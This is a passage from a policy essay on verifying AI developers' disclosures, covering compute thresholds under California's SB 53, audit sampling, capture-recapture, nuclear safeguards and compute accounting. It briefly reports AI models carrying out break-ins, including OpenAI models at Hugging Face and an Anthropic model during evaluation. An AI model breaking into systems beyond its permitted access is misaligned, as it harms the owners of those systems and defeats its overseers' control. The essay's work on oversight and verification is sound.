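Both laws count the computation used to train a model but not the computation it uses when it works on a task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving once the computation per task exceeds the most they used in training from models that keep improving beyond that point. Tillman calls the latter ability compute extrapolation and argues that it makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder. The same weights file might be harmless when a user spends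 ten dollars on a task and dangerous when the user spends ten thousand. A developer that tested only at the lower budget could list the model and report its results accurately without revealing the danger. Reporting the budget with each result would help.

### The Anthropic figures of December 2026

All this concerns models near or above a threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the disclosure in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the total that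 SB 53 uses.

Anthropic did not list which models are above the threshold and which are below it. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used fewer. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so the law would not require the system cards that Anthropic publishes for models below the threshold.

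The same would be true of incident reports. The statute requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models but only encourages it to report those involving other foundation models. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.6, California could not have required a report on that model's break-in, even if the break-in had injured someone.

According to IT之家, McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimated how much computation the company used for training, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. A threshold of 10^26 alone may therefore miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

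McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for SB 53 not covering the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models, but that may be only part of the explanation. According to Pho, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and "threshold" could refer to harm as easily as to computation. Even under a threshold of 10^25, the break-in would have had to fit one of the law's four narrow kinds of incident. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't have other developers' training figures.

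*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on the day of McCandlish's disclosure, shows how hard it can be to count models from outside. Its charts include three unreleased "internal models" from August, September and November 2026, as 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The charts plot pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If the three models have different losses, they can't be versions of one base model that differ only in reinforcement learning. They could still come from three separate pretraining runs or from one run that Anthropic kept extending. The Commission's guidelines would probably treat the separate runs as three models and the extended run as one.

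### Capability triggers and reporting by company

If training computation doesn't reliably predict what a model can do, a law could refer to capability directly. For example, it might require a report on any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. The rule would cover efficient, distilled and merged models with that capability, however much computation their training used.

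A capability trigger has a serious weakness for verifying completeness, though, because nobody knows that the duty applies until the developer runs the test. A company that never tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks has nothing to report, and one that tests it on a small budget or without giving it tools may get a reassuring result. The duty also begins late, since nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. An inspector who suspected an omission would have to find the unreported model and then test it, whereas under a compute threshold she could at least ask how the developer had used its chips.

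Pretraining loss lies between the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In the example, a limit on loss would cover the base model but not the next 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

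Another approach is to make the company the unit. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Which companies to include is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists this decision among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

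In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company regularly disclose how it divides its computing among uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64 percent of computing goes to research on AI capabilities, 19 percent goes to serving customers and 7 percent sits idle. The auditor would work from a log of every job. Their sample log lists the type of work, user, kind of chip, chip-hours, model and data for each job. Its largest entry is a research job of 96,000 chip-hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar breakdown of the company's own computing.

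A company can fill in such a log without deciding what counts as a model, and it gains nothing by splitting the work into smaller runs because it has to account for all of it. But the public disclosure gives only totals. A company could train an alarming model, include the computation under research and publish accurate percentages. Reporting by company therefore shows how much AI development is going on, but not what it produced.

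A registry could supply the missing detail. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models in the United States. California recently passed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors rather than models. A model registry would still need a rule for what counts as one model, but the choice would matter less if the registry recorded which models were derived from which. Each entry would need a hash of the weights, the entries it came from, the computation added, and the product names in use. The example would have five entries, with links from the base model to the large model and from the large model to both variants and the small model. California could count the entries above 10^26 and the Commission could group them by lifecycle, without relying on the developer's judgment of what counts as a substantial change.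 A model merged from ten others would list all ten as parents. The registry would still depend on developers to enter their models.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, the factors it must consider include outside verifiability, whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and how simple that is to work out. A capability trigger does badly on the last two, while a compute threshold does well because developers plan the size of a large run in advance and the calculation is easy once the law has specified what to count.

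The December figures weaken the argument that computation is verifiable, because outsiders had been estimating the computation behind Claude models from public information and had generally guessed too high. But an auditor with access to the training logs and the hardware would not have to guess, and computation leaves physical traces even if the developer keeps no records. The figures show that a threshold of 10^26 is too high for a developer as efficient as Anthropic, which is a reason to lower it. McCandlish himself still describes computation as an important foundation of AI development.

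A lower threshold, however, would also cover smaller runs, which are much easier to hide. With chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days, while a run of 10^25 needs about 3,200. The smaller run is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues' scheme would cover. If algorithms go on improving, the threshold will have to fall again. backslashN has this worry about international agreements, many of which would rely on monitoring large clusters, and suggests that unmonitored computing may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if it isn't already.

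A threshold can still be useful if the law doesn't treat it as a measure of danger. It can identify the companies that have to keep records and answer questions, and those companies can then report on all their significant models, including the ones below the threshold. Anthropic would qualify with a single model above 10^26, and its duties would no longer depend on how efficiently it trained the rest. A company that trained only efficient models would still be exempt, so the law would need a second test for companies, such as the development spending test in RAISE Act 2.0.

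## How much does a search that finds nothing prove?

An inspector who looks for a hidden training run will usually find nothing. How much that should reassure anyone depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that she would have found a hidden run if there was one. Finding nothing is good evidence that there wasn't one when that probability is close to 1, and no evidence when it is zero.

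Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a search that finds nothing should lower an inspector's suspicion. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has hidden a training run, and that her search would find half of such runs. Out of 1,000 developers like this one, 100 have a hidden run. She finds 50 of those runs and finds nothing at the other 950 developers. Fifty of those 950 are hiding a run, so the chance of a hidden run after a search that finds nothing is about 5.3 percent. If her search would find 90 percent of hidden runs, she finds nothing at 910 developers, ten of which are hiding a run, so the chance is about 1.1 percent.

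Suppose p is the probability, before the search, that the developer has left something undisclosed, and d is the probability that the search would find it if so. If the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability from p to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). When d is zero, the probability stays at p.

| Chance of a hidden run before the search | After a clean search that finds 50% of runs | 90% | 99% |
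| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A regulator who trusts the developer and a rival government that doesn't can agree completely about how good the search was and still disagree about what it showed.

### When the search itself may have failed

The detection probability is usually an estimate, and it can be badly wrong in a particular case. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes an example. The plane disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing.

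French investigators later asked Stone and colleagues to work out where the wreck probably was, which meant deciding how much weight to give that silence. Within 1,730 meters of a ship's path, the sensors had at least a 90 percent chance of picking up a working beacon. Earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving. The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was 92 percent if they survived or failed independently, and 72 percent if they always survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues used a weighted average of 77 percent to lower the probability that the wreck was in any area the ships had covered.

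The wreck was in one of those places, and both beacons had apparently failed in the crash. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map assuming neither worked. Searchers using sonar found the wreck in a high-probability area of that map in April 2011, after a week. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that they would not have found it if they had ruled out the area the ships had already covered.

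Stone and colleagues made two other allowances that an inspector of AI developers could copy. They gave no sensor more than a 90 percent chance of detecting its target, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. They also assumed a 70 percent chance that the first six days of searching the ocean surface had been useless for some unknown reason.

Suppose our inspector's search would find 90 percent of hidden runs if it works, but there is a 30 percent chance that it doesn't work at all, perhaps because the developer has learned how to fool her instruments. Her overall chance of finding a hidden run is then 63 percent, and a clean search lowers a 10 percent suspicion to 3.9 percent instead of 1.1 percent. Repeating the search can't lower it below 3.2 percent, because the repetitions would all fail for the same reason, so she would need a different kind of search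 to go lower.

Researchers can sometimes measure the probability of detection in advance, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) does for power readings. But an average detection rate may not apply to the case that matters. For example, Anthropic's July search could not have found the fourth break-in, which was not in the transcripts it covered.

### What a clean sample shows

An inspector often has too many records to read, so she takes a sample. Suppose she picks 300 test logs at random and finds nothing wrong. If 1 percent of all the logs were faulty, the chance that her sample would contain no faulty ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of faults is below about 1 percent. After n clean items, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

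Medical researchers use this rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, but also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If our inspector recognizes only half of the faulty logs she reads, her limit doubles to 2 percent.

A limit of 1 percent would still allow 1,000 faulty logs out of 100,000. Random samples are also bad at finding rare events. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 evaluation runs in Anthropic's July review would have had about a 0.6 percent chance of including at least one of the three break-ins. A 95 percent chance would have required a sample of about 89,000 runs.

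Searching everything is better than sampling when looking for a handful of serious events among a huge number of harmless ones. The PCAOB's evidence standard lists effective automation as one reason for an auditor to examine every item, and Anthropic's later, wider search of its transcripts was largely automated. A full search has no sampling error, but the software may still miss an incident. The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but this doesn't prove much, because a search that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. It proves even less if the staff had those four in mind when they designed the search.

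The rule of three also assumes that the inspector chose her sample size in advance. A tester who keeps going until she has had 300 clean results in a row will get them eventually, even if 1 percent of results are bad. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever the developer decides to stop testing. They tried it on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence.

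This guarantee holds for the mix of tasks the developer expects after release. The developer can test on a different mix if it knows how the two differ and corrects for the difference. But testing a model only on office work would reveal little about how it behaves when asked to attack a computer.

### Starting from evidence outside the list

These figures apply only to the sampling frame, the list from which the inspector draws her sample. If the developer supplies that list, 300 clean records are no evidence about records missing from it. Tracing avoids this problem by using a different frame. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, directs auditors looking for omitted items to sample from a source that includes them.

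Auditors have a standard procedure for finding debts that a company has left out of its books, called the search for unrecorded liabilities. A company may want to leave out some unpaid bills because it looks healthier with fewer debts. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, suggests looking at payments made after the accounting period ended, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and records of goods that arrived without a matching bill.

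For example, the auditor might pick an €80,000 payment from late January, find the invoice, and see that the goods arrived on December 20. The company already owed the money at the end of the year, so she checks whether the debt is on the company's December list of debts. The method works because the supplier will still want to be paid even if the company leaves the debt off its list.

She can also ask the supplier directly. According to PCAOB's *AS 2310*, asking an outside party to fill in the amount may be more reliable than showing it the company's figure and asking if it agrees. The standard warns against relying solely on letters that ask for a reply only if something is wrong. A supplier that doesn't answer may agree with the figure or may never have opened the letter, so these letters have a low probability of detecting an error.

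An auditor of an AI developer could ask a cloud company how many chip-hours it sold the developer in March and trace a sample of the billed jobs to the developer's declaration. If she picks 60 jobs at random and matches all of them to declared work, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, on the share of jobs that are unaccounted for. A single enormous job could still be the hidden run, so she should also check all of the largest jobs individually. *AS 2315* gives similar advice about items that could each be big enough to matter.

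Her result would cover only the jobs that this cloud company billed. If a developer owns its data centers, there would be no invoices, and she would need some other record of the jobs run there. The record also has to be independent of the declaration. If the developer compiles both from the same internal database, a run missing from the database will be missing from both, and the two will still match.

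Anthropic's discovery of the fourth break-in, while its staff were compiling transcripts for METR, was something like an accidental version of tracing.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Tracing finds particular omissions, while capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many remain. An ecologist catches some fish from a lake, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

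The same reasoning works for lists. Suppose a developer's security team has recorded 40 incidents. An outside evaluator, working separately, has recorded 30, and 20 of those are also on the security team's list. The team caught 20 of the evaluator's 30, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of all incidents, there were 60 in total (40 × 30 / 20). The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so about ten are on neither.

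*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted version of this formula, which would give 59.5 here. The paper also lists the conditions for trusting the formula. The population must be clearly defined and stay the same. Researchers must be able to tell when two entries refer to the same case. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the lists must be independent.

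For an AI developer, the most obvious problem is that the two lists may not be independent. Suppose the security team had passed many of its cases to the evaluator, so that 28 of the evaluator's 30 were on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 43. The lists would contain 42 different incidents, so only one would seem to be missing, even if the true total was still 60. If cases on one list were less likely to appear on the other, the estimate would be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both errors and notes that researchers need at least one more list to test whether two lists are dependent.

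More lists may not settle the matter, though. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines an attempt to count the people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine. There were three lists, of people in drug treatment, people arrested for possession and people on probation, with 192,551 names between them. But courts and probation officers send people to treatment, so many of the overlaps came from referrals and were not evidence of the total. Four statistical models, each with different assumptions about how the lists were related, fitted the data perfectly. Their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model would have selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts thought impossible, and adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised that estimate to 1.6 million.

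A developer that hands transcripts to an evaluator is also making a referral. Concealment is a bigger problem, because an incident that the developer keeps out of its own records and away from evaluators has almost no chance of appearing on either list, however much the lists overlap. Capture-recapture is therefore more useful to a developer that wants to know how much its own teams have overlooked than to an outsider who suspects it of hiding something.

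### Claims with a limit

The claim that a developer has no undisclosed training runs covers runs of any size, on any machine, at any time, including an experiment on one chip three years ago, and no inspector could have much chance of finding all of those. If the claim is only that the developer has done no undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP since January, an inspector can at least estimate how likely she would be to notice one, because at the chip speeds assumed earlier it would occupy about 3,200 chips for 90 days.

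Auditors routinely set bounds of this kind. They try to show only that accounts contain no material errors, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Before sampling, an auditor decides how much error she could tolerate. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the limit is $50,000 in an account of $1 million.

Baker and colleagues, whose scheme also has a lower limit, suggest that a verifier might accept 90 percent confidence. They also consider a developer that stays just below the limit in several places, for example with one undeclared run in a known data center and another in a hidden one. They propose setting a lower limit for each check than for the whole, perhaps half. To support a claim about 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would then look for anything above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Auditors likewise normally tolerate less error in the part of an account they sample than in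 the whole account.

A claim that there is no hidden run "with 95 percent probability" can mean either that the inspector had a 95 percent chance of finding a run if there was one (the detection probability), or that there is now a 95 percent chance that no run exists. If a search with a 95 percent detection probability finds nothing, someone who thought beforehand that a hidden run was as likely as not should now see a 4.8 percent chance of one, while someone who was 90 percent sure there was one should still see a 31 percent chance. Governments that distrust each other are more likely to agree on the detection probability than on the chance that a run exists, so a treaty or law would do better to specify the detection probability.

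Safety findings are harder to bound because they have no natural unit of size. Anthropic, for example, said it found no other incidents "of similar or worse severity". Outsiders could test a claim like this only if the developer said which kinds of incident it looked for, which records it searched and how likely the search was to flag a real case. The developer could estimate that likelihood by having someone else plant realistic examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

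## What have nuclear inspectors learned about proving absence?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) probably has more practice than anyone in stating formally that it has found nothing undeclared. Most states have promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects their nuclear material to check whether they are keeping that promise, work it calls safeguards. For the first few decades it concentrated on material that states had declared, and those inspections did not reveal Iraq's large weapons program, which came to light in 1991.

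### Counting plutonium

The basic method, material accountancy, resembles bookkeeping. Inspectors take the plutonium a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If the staff find only 247 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and no instrument is exact, so the gap doesn't prove theft. But an operator who did steal plutonium could also falsify the books, so inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras.

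The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines this as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The agency's traditional inspection criteria aimed for a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity where the risk was greatest, and accepted as little as 20 percent for less sensitive material.

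At a large plant, accountancy alone can't come close to meeting that target. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year might measure it with a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kg. If the inspector wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, she can react only when more than about 130 kg appears to be missing. She would then have a 90 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the agency's own measure. Balancing the accounts more often helps, and so do the cameras.

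In 2003 Japan's government acknowledged that its Tokai reprocessing plant had come up 206 kg short over 25 years, about 3 percent of the plutonium it should have separated. Officials later traced most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of what had gone in, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Yet 2003 was the first year for which the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) the agency has reached the same conclusion every year since. The IAEA evidently accepts a gap in the accounts if it makes sense given everything else the agency knows about the country.

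### Iraq

Accountancy can't detect plutonium or uranium that was never recorded. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. The reactor fuel there included highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union. Inspectors repeatedly found the declared material in place, as late as November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

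After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear activities and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's declarations in April 1991 left out the weapons program. But a defector had described large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned, and American intelligence helped inspectors look for them. In June, guards kept a team out of a barracks where the machines were thought to be. A few days later, at another site, inspectors photographed trucks driving off with the equipment while guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. In September, another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards surrounded the team in a parking lot for four days.

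Much of the program was at sites the agency had never visited, such as the enrichment plant at Tarmiya, but some was at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor under safeguards and separated a few grams of plutonium. It therefore had secret facilities and had secretly used known ones, the two possibilities that Baker and colleagues distinguish for AI. The inspectors' chance of detecting either had been close to zero, so years of clean reports about the declared fuel were almost no evidence about undeclared activity.

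Even with access to the whole country, inspectors did not find everything quickly. In August 1990 Iraq started a crash project to extract the enriched uranium from its inspected fuel and make one bomb before anyone noticed. Inspectors learned of this only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan.

### South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency an inventory of its nuclear material that October. It had run a pilot enrichment plant outside full safeguards for more than a decade, so inspectors had to establish whether the inventory was complete without an earlier one to check it against. They did this by working out how much enriched uranium the plant could have made.

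An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large stream of depleted waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and all the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one of the two streams. If a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium to make product enriched to 90 percent, and the waste contains 0.30 percent uranium-235, it must have made about 458 kg of product. If the owner declares 400 kg, the inspector can ask about the other 58 kg. But if the waste actually contains 0.28 percent, the plant made about 480 kg. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the waste changes the estimate by 22 kg, most of the amount needed for a bomb.

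The inspectors went through years of the plant's operating records. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had no evidence of an incomplete inventory, despite apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balance. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before it joined the treaty. The agency added weapons experts to its team, compared the dismantling records with the uranium, visited the former weapons sites and watched the South Africans fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. In September 1993 it concluded that, within the uncertainty of the data, the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount.

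The 1991 inventory had apparently been complete, since it included the uranium from the dismantled bombs. It didn't record that the uranium had come from bombs, and the rules didn't require it to. A developer's complete list of training runs could similarly omit what the company found when it tested the models.

South Africa was also an unusually easy case. The plant had closed, its records survived, and the government wanted to be believed and let inspectors into places they ordinarily had no right to visit. Even so, the uncertainty in the material balance was too large for the calculation to rule out a small hidden stock. The agency was confident partly because everything else the South Africans told and showed it was consistent.

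### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

The agency's existing agreements entitled it to verify that declarations were complete, but gave it few means of doing so. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. The state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, provided they can still do their job.

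Inspectors also began to wipe dust from surfaces, because work with uranium or plutonium leaves particles that laboratories can analyze one at a time. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. The samples pointed to several campaigns, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

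For a state with both agreements, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To do so, its staff must compare the state's declarations with their own inspection results, satellite images, published information and tips from other governments, and resolve any inconsistencies. They must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or misused declared facilities, and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in the country as a whole. If the agency hasn't finished looking for undeclared activities, it concludes only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities.

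For 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded only that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It still considered it very likely that a building destroyed there in 2007 had been an undeclared reactor. Both statements can be true, but a reader who missed the word "declared" could think the agency had ruled out undeclared activity. AI developers and their auditors could now adopt the same distinction by saying whether a conclusion covers only what was disclosed or also rules out undisclosed work.

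In the latest statement, for 2025, 75 of the 138 states with both agreements hold the broader conclusion. Evaluation of the other 63 continues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The figure was 32 out of 75 in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006*, so the share has risen only from 43 to 54 percent in 19 years. South Africa has the conclusion, but Iraq was still waiting for it in the statement for 2023, more than three decades after the inspectors' discoveries.

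A state can also lose the broader conclusion. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records one state for which the agency could no longer draw it. In Ukraine, the agency has found no sign of a weapons effort, but it withholds the conclusion because the war prevents it from reaching some of the declared material.

The agency attaches no probability to the broader conclusion. It can calculate the chance of detecting a theft of declared plutonium, but not the chance of detecting a secret program, because nobody knows how many there have been. A finding of "no indication" is a judgment that the search was good enough. Once a state has the broader conclusion, inspectors can visit its declared facilities less often. This gives states a reason to cooperate, but a mistaken conclusion could lead to less inspection where more would be useful.

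### Does any of this carry over to AI?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think much of the nuclear experience applies to AI. They argue that inspectors cope with the difficulty of proving a negative in three ways, all visible in the nuclear cases: they organize the work around declarations, look separately for omissions and inconsistencies, and make use of limits on the supply of some essential input. For AI, that input would be computing power. They expect that with a few years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules about what happens in data centers, even if algorithms improve quickly and developers spread training over many sites.

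Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, and propose using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence alongside technical measures. The Iraqi case supports this proposal, since a defector told people what to look for. Baker and colleagues concede that developers could probably get around the technical measures until much more research has been done.

AI inspectors would have much less physical evidence to work with than nuclear inspectors do. Uranium dust can reveal a program long after it has ended. In June 2025, the IAEA judged that three undeclared places in Iran had belonged to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran's efforts to clean them up had not removed all the evidence. A chip that trained a secret model last year has no similar residue. Training uses electricity and gives off heat, but an inspector who arrives later has to rely on logs made at the time.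 South Africa's operating records were useful because inspectors could check them against uranium that still existed.

Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so an inspector who finds a shortfall in March can look for the material in April. An hour of a chip's time, by contrast, is gone once it has passed, whether the chip spent it training a model or sitting idle. Plutonium and advanced chips are more alike in that both are hard to make. Harack and colleagues point out that secret chip production could undermine any count of known chips, but also that a country has limited money and engineers, so whatever it puts into known production is unavailable for secret production.

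The most fundamental difference between nuclear material and AI models is probably that models can be copied. A state that gives up 8 kg of plutonium no longer has it. South Africa could melt down its bombs and let inspectors weigh the metal, but a developer can delete a model in front of an inspector and keep a copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely hard to show that nobody has copied a piece of data. They also consider robust agreements against developing cyberweapons infeasible, because states can build and stockpile them in secret. A finished model is more like a cyberweapon than a bomb in this respect, which is a good reason to monitor training rather than search for finished models.

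AI also changes faster. The 8 kg figure has stood for decades because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, but a compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. The agency reports its conclusions once a year, some months after the year has ended, which would be too slow for AI. A developer can train a model in 90 days and start using it internally the next day.

A party may refuse inspection for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. Similarly, an AI company that turns an auditor away may be hiding a model, or it may be guarding its algorithms from competitors. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a failure to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do. Access rules have to address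 the concern about competitors before a refusal can be strong evidence of one.

Harack and colleagues call the history of controlling strategic technology mixed. On a pessimistic reading, they write, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Even an established inspection system can fail quickly, as it did in Iran. Inspectors lost access to the bombed facilities after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. A year later, the International Atomic Energy Agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, as Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities in Iran*. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, which inspectors had still not seen by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned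 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A company is less able than Iran to resist inspection. Its government can fine it, search its offices and order its staff to testify, whereas the IAEA depends on the consent of states or the backing of the Security Council. A national regulator could therefore find out more about a developer than the agency can about a reluctant state. Inspection under an international agreement would be harder, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, which accept safeguards only at facilities the agency picks from a list each state offers. In 2023 the agency applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries, and its conclusion covered only the nuclear material at those facilities.

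## Can a developer's computing be reconciled with its declared runs?

An inspector could account for an AI developer's computation much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. She would calculate how much computation the developer's chips could have done in a year, subtract the work the developer says they did, and ask about the difference. Researchers call this compute accounting, and the part left unexplained is the residual. If the residual is smaller than the smallest training run the developer had to declare, the developer can't have hidden such a run on those chips.

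The calculation has two lines:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

residual = capacity − (declared training + experiments + service to users)

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

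Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 percent utilization. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the chips can do about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The developer declares 2 × 10^26 for training runs, 4 × 10^26 for experiments and 6 × 10^26 for serving users. That leaves 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5 percent of the total, which is too little for an undeclared run of 10^26.

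Now suppose the developer has a million chips and again accounts for 95 percent of their computing. The remaining 5 percent is 6.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for six training runs at the threshold. The unexplained share is the same as before, but a larger fleet makes it a larger amount of computing, while the threshold stays fixed.

| Chips | Capacity in a year (FLOP) | A 5% residual | Largest residual that rules out a 10^26 run | The same for a 10^25 run |
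| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 7.9% | 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 0.79% | 0.08% |

Large plutonium plants have the same problem, since a 1 percent measurement error there can amount to enough plutonium for ten bombs. But AI chip fleets grow much faster than plutonium plants. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An H100 has about the peak speed assumed here. At 40 percent utilization, a 5 percent residual would have been too small for a threshold run at the end of 2023 but large enough for about eleven at the end of 2025.

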